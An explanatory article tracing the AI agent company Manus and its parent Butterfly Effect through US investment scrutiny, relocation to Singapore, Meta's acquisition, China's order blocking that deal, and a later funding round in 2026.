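In April 2025, less than two months after Manus launched, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. Earlier backers Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, and Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. Press reports valued the company at about $500 million, roughly five times its value at the end of 2024. The company has never confirmed that valuation, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of what followed.

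### The Treasury review

On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the US Treasury was reviewing the American firm's investment in Manus. Since January 2025, a Treasury programme has required American investors to report certain investments in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which include China.

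Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply because Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company and Manus did not train its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

The first reason used a common criticism of Xiao's products, that they were wrappers, as a legal defence, since a wrapper develops no model that would concern the Treasury. But Manus had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen, so the argument depended on adapting a model being different from building one. The second reason looks weaker because most of the company's researchers and engineers worked in China, regardless of where its parent was registered.

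### The move to Singapore

In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore, along with the three founders and about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China, mainly core technical staff. It laid off the rest. Chambers writes that most of the China-based staff relocated, but by the reported numbers only about a third did. The company also closed its Chinese social media accounts, blocked access to Manus from mainland China and shelved a Chinese version it had planned with Alibaba's Qwen team.

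Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) connects this break with China to the Benchmark investment and the Treasury's screening. GMT8 Press' *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* also points to commercial trouble, with monthly active users falling from 20 million in March to 10 million after Manus opened to everyone in May. The March figure can hardly be a count of users, because Manus still required invitation codes then. It may refer to website visitors. The company's revenue that summer doesn't suggest a shrinking business either.

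The founders had worried about their ties to China before the Treasury became involved. Earlier in 2025 they declined investment from several Chinese local governments because they feared it would bring scrutiny in Western markets. Xiao encouraged other founders to go global, but said founders cannot control geopolitics.

The move seems to have worked in Washington, where the review largely faded as a concern, according to the Wall Street Journal. In China, some commentators accused the company of "running away". Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers developed the early version of Manus, still existed as a Chinese company after the move. Xiao had owned 28% of it in early 2025. In TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) dates its founding to April 2022, some months before the date Feng gives for Butterfly Effect.

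### Meta's offer

On 20 August 2025, Ji announced in Singapore that Manus had reached an annual run rate of $90 million, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). On 17 December, Manus put its annual recurring revenue at more than $100 million and its total run rate, which includes usage-based fees, at more than $125 million. It also said it had grown by over 20% a month since releasing version 1.5 in October. If that growth rate applies to the total, the run rate in October was about $87 million, slightly less than in August, so growth had probably stalled until the new version came out.

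Twelve days later, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The company had been looking for new investment at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached it. Neither side disclosed the price, and press estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion. Even the lowest estimate was four times the valuation at which Benchmark had invested eight months earlier.

Meta planned to keep selling Manus and to build its technology into products such as Meta AI. For Xiao, the sale offered a solution to an old problem, since an application company inside Meta would no longer have to find its own customers or pay for its own growth. *Manus Joins Meta*, a January 2026 post on a forum of the investment association CFA UK, says that he joined Meta's leadership under its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, and took about 100 employees with him. The post is a weak source, but the arrangement would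 make sense because it would have placed Manus among Meta's businesses rather than its research laboratories.

Meta also promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. This reassured American officials, but to Chinese officials it meant that a successful company built by Chinese engineers was leaving for good.

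### Beijing's response

On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce spokesperson, He Yadong, announced a review of whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026).

In March the Washington Post reported that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal reported instead that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, but had not formally banned them from doing so. The two may have had little choice but to follow this advice. On 2 April the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

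Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) names them as Xiao and Ji. An unnamed source told the Singapore newspaper that the restrictions on both had ended by October. By then Xiao had travelled between China and Singapore, and he was in Singapore when Manus 2.0 came out on 28 September.

On 27 April, the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted that the office's statement was one line long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution".

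### The legal grounds

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could treat this as foreign investment in China:

1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly".
2. The security review rules, in force since 2021, apply when a foreign buyer gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services.
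3. The order concerned a "project" rather than shares in a Singapore company. Officials may therefore have regarded the early work in Beijing, the move abroad and the sale as one continuous matter.
4. If the reviewers find that a completed deal affects national security, the parties have to restore the earlier state of affairs. They cannot appeal.

The third step is an inference, because the order gives no reasons. The security review is the only legal ground China is known to have applied. In January, the Commerce Ministry listed other rules to check, but it has not publicly found that Meta or Manus broke any of them.

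Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, suggests in *The Meta-Manus deal* that China acted because of the loss of AI technology, the transfer of data and skilled staff, an apparent attempt to escape Chinese regulation, and the benefit to an American rival.

The argument about data is hard to assess because Manus sold only abroad and nobody outside the company knows how much Chinese data it held. The argument about technology exports is also uncertain, because the catalogue entry that Chambers found does not obviously cover an agent made for foreign customers. The entry, on information processing in China's catalogue of restricted technologies, covers speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

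The attempt to escape regulation is probably closer to the real reason for the ban. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese state media had condemned the company for "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning it had tried to wash off its Chinese origins. A ban would also discourage other founders from doing the same. Zhou believes this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 rules.

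NDRC spokesman Li Chao later said that the commission had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment", as Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. This is compatible with the order, because Meta took the whole company, whereas Benchmark had bought a minority stake.

The two governments had also reached opposite views of Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had argued that it was not the kind of AI developer Washington needed to watch, and a year later Beijing treated it as a matter of national security.

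### Taking the deal apart

Meta chose not to fight the order, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China would not let Meta keep Manus*. In mid-June, Meta announced that it was cutting ties with Manus, and Bloomberg reported that Meta had begun separating the two companies' operations and data.

Reversing the sale required a buyer for the company. 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026) mentions reports from June that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Meta's shares at the original price. In July, Tencent was reportedly in talks to become the largest shareholder. A person close to the deal later told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, HSG and other investors had raised the money and repaid Meta. The final price and the size of each investor's stake remain undisclosed.

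The same person said Manus's earlier investors had already received their returns when Meta bought the company. So Tencent and HSG were buying back into a business they had sold months before. Benchmark is not among the buyers named in these reports. If it stayed out, it may have left with about four times its money. Whether Xiao and his co-founders kept, returned or reinvested their own proceeds is unknown.

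On 11 August, Manus announced its return to independence in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) and said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the date of Meta's purchase. Affected users could back up their data until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August. They then lost access to their accounts until 25 August, when they could start restoring the data. Stanciuc gave the backup deadline as 24 August, a day later than the actual one.

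Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name, and said that no security incident was involved. It did not disclose how many users the deletion affected. People could upload the same files again two days later, so the purpose may have been to remove the records created under Meta's ownership and let users decide whether to entrust their data to the new owners.

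On 1 September Manus formally resumed independent operations and announced that its founding team would continue to lead the company. The announcement did not name the founders, but Xiao and Zhang posted about the company's plans in October, and Lianhe Zaobao still described Ji as chief scientist.

### The October 2026 round

On 8 October, Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG Capital led the round, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Lianhe Zaobao's source said all of it was new money for the company, separate from the sum that went to Meta.

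The widely quoted $4 billion valuation comes from the press, not from the company. 张's *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Butterfly Effect planned to raise $500 million at that valuation. Lianhe Zaobao says the figure includes the new money. If so, this round's investors bought about an eighth of the company.

| | Reported value | Annual run rate | Value divided by run rate |
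|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | $2 billion (lowest estimate) | $100 million, recurring revenue only | 20 |
| Funding round, October 2026 | $4 billion | $400–500 million, estimated | 8–10 |

The company's value doubled, but its price per dollar of revenue fell by about half. The fall was smaller if Meta's multiple is calculated from the total run rate of $125 million for December 2025, which makes it 16. The October investors had reasons to be careful. 张 reports a market view that independent agent companies are running out of room as OpenAI and Anthropic build agents into their main products. The NDRC had also made another sale to an American technology company very unlikely, and such a sale is one of the main ways investors get their money out.

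The revenue estimate for 2026 is less reliable than the earlier figures. OraCore's *Manus hits $450M run rate amid Meta deal fallout* cites the research firm Sacra for an estimate of $450 million in annualised revenue by June. The company does not appear to have confirmed the figure. The article also wrongly says Manus spent 2024 in a free beta, though the product came out in March 2025.

If the estimate is right, Meta's distribution may explain part of the growth, but nobody has published a breakdown. As a rough comparison, at Manus's earlier growth rate of 20% a month, a run rate of $125 million in December would have reached about $373 million by June without Meta's help, less than $80 million short of the estimate. But few companies sustain such growth for eight months in a row, and Manus might have slowed down without Meta. The June run rate does not show how much revenue survived the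 separation, so the October investors may have paid a higher multiple than the table suggests.

Manus's profitability is also unknown. At the early reported cost of about $2 in Anthropic fees for an average task, 19 tasks would have used up a $39 monthly subscription. Manus has since shortened its tasks and reported lower running costs, but it has not published a current cost per task.

### Xiao's position in December 2026

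Xiao leads Butterfly Effect again, and 张 gives his title as chief executive. Xiao compares the company's strategy to selling computers, because one machine can be used for work, creative projects and entertainment. Manus and the new personal assistant Cue run on shared infrastructure for the same reason.

Butterfly Effect keeps its overseas headquarters in Singapore but is growing in Beijing. On the day it announced the funding, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. Xiao said the company received more than a thousand résumés within a day of launching Manus 2.0. It is also assembling a team to make a product for the Chinese market and is working with Chinese model developers, 凤凰网 reports. This reverses the 2025 decision to leave China. The new product will need Chinese models instead of American ones such as Claude.

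Lianhe Zaobao's source says that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. The company has not published its shareholders' stakes, including Xiao's. His 28% of the Beijing company is a poor guide to his current stake because it predates the Benchmark round, the sale and the buyback.

Manus may list on a stock market, but the evidence is weak. Begeek's *L’échec avec Meta n’a pas freiné les ambitions de Manus* (2026) reports that Manus is considering a listing in Hong Kong, and 香港商報's *Manus母企蝴蝶效應完成新一輪逾5億美元上市前融資 博裕投資、IDG資本領投* (2026) calls the October round "pre-listing" financing. Butterfly Effect does not appear to have announced a plan to list.

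On 30 November Xiao set up another company in Beijing, 蝴蝶新生科技 (roughly "Butterfly Rebirth Technology"). According to Jiemian News, which cited company records, he owns all of it, its registered capital is 1,000 yuan (about $140), and its stated business includes AI application software. Its connection to Butterfly Effect is undisclosed, but it could be intended for the planned Chinese product or for a reorganisation of the group.
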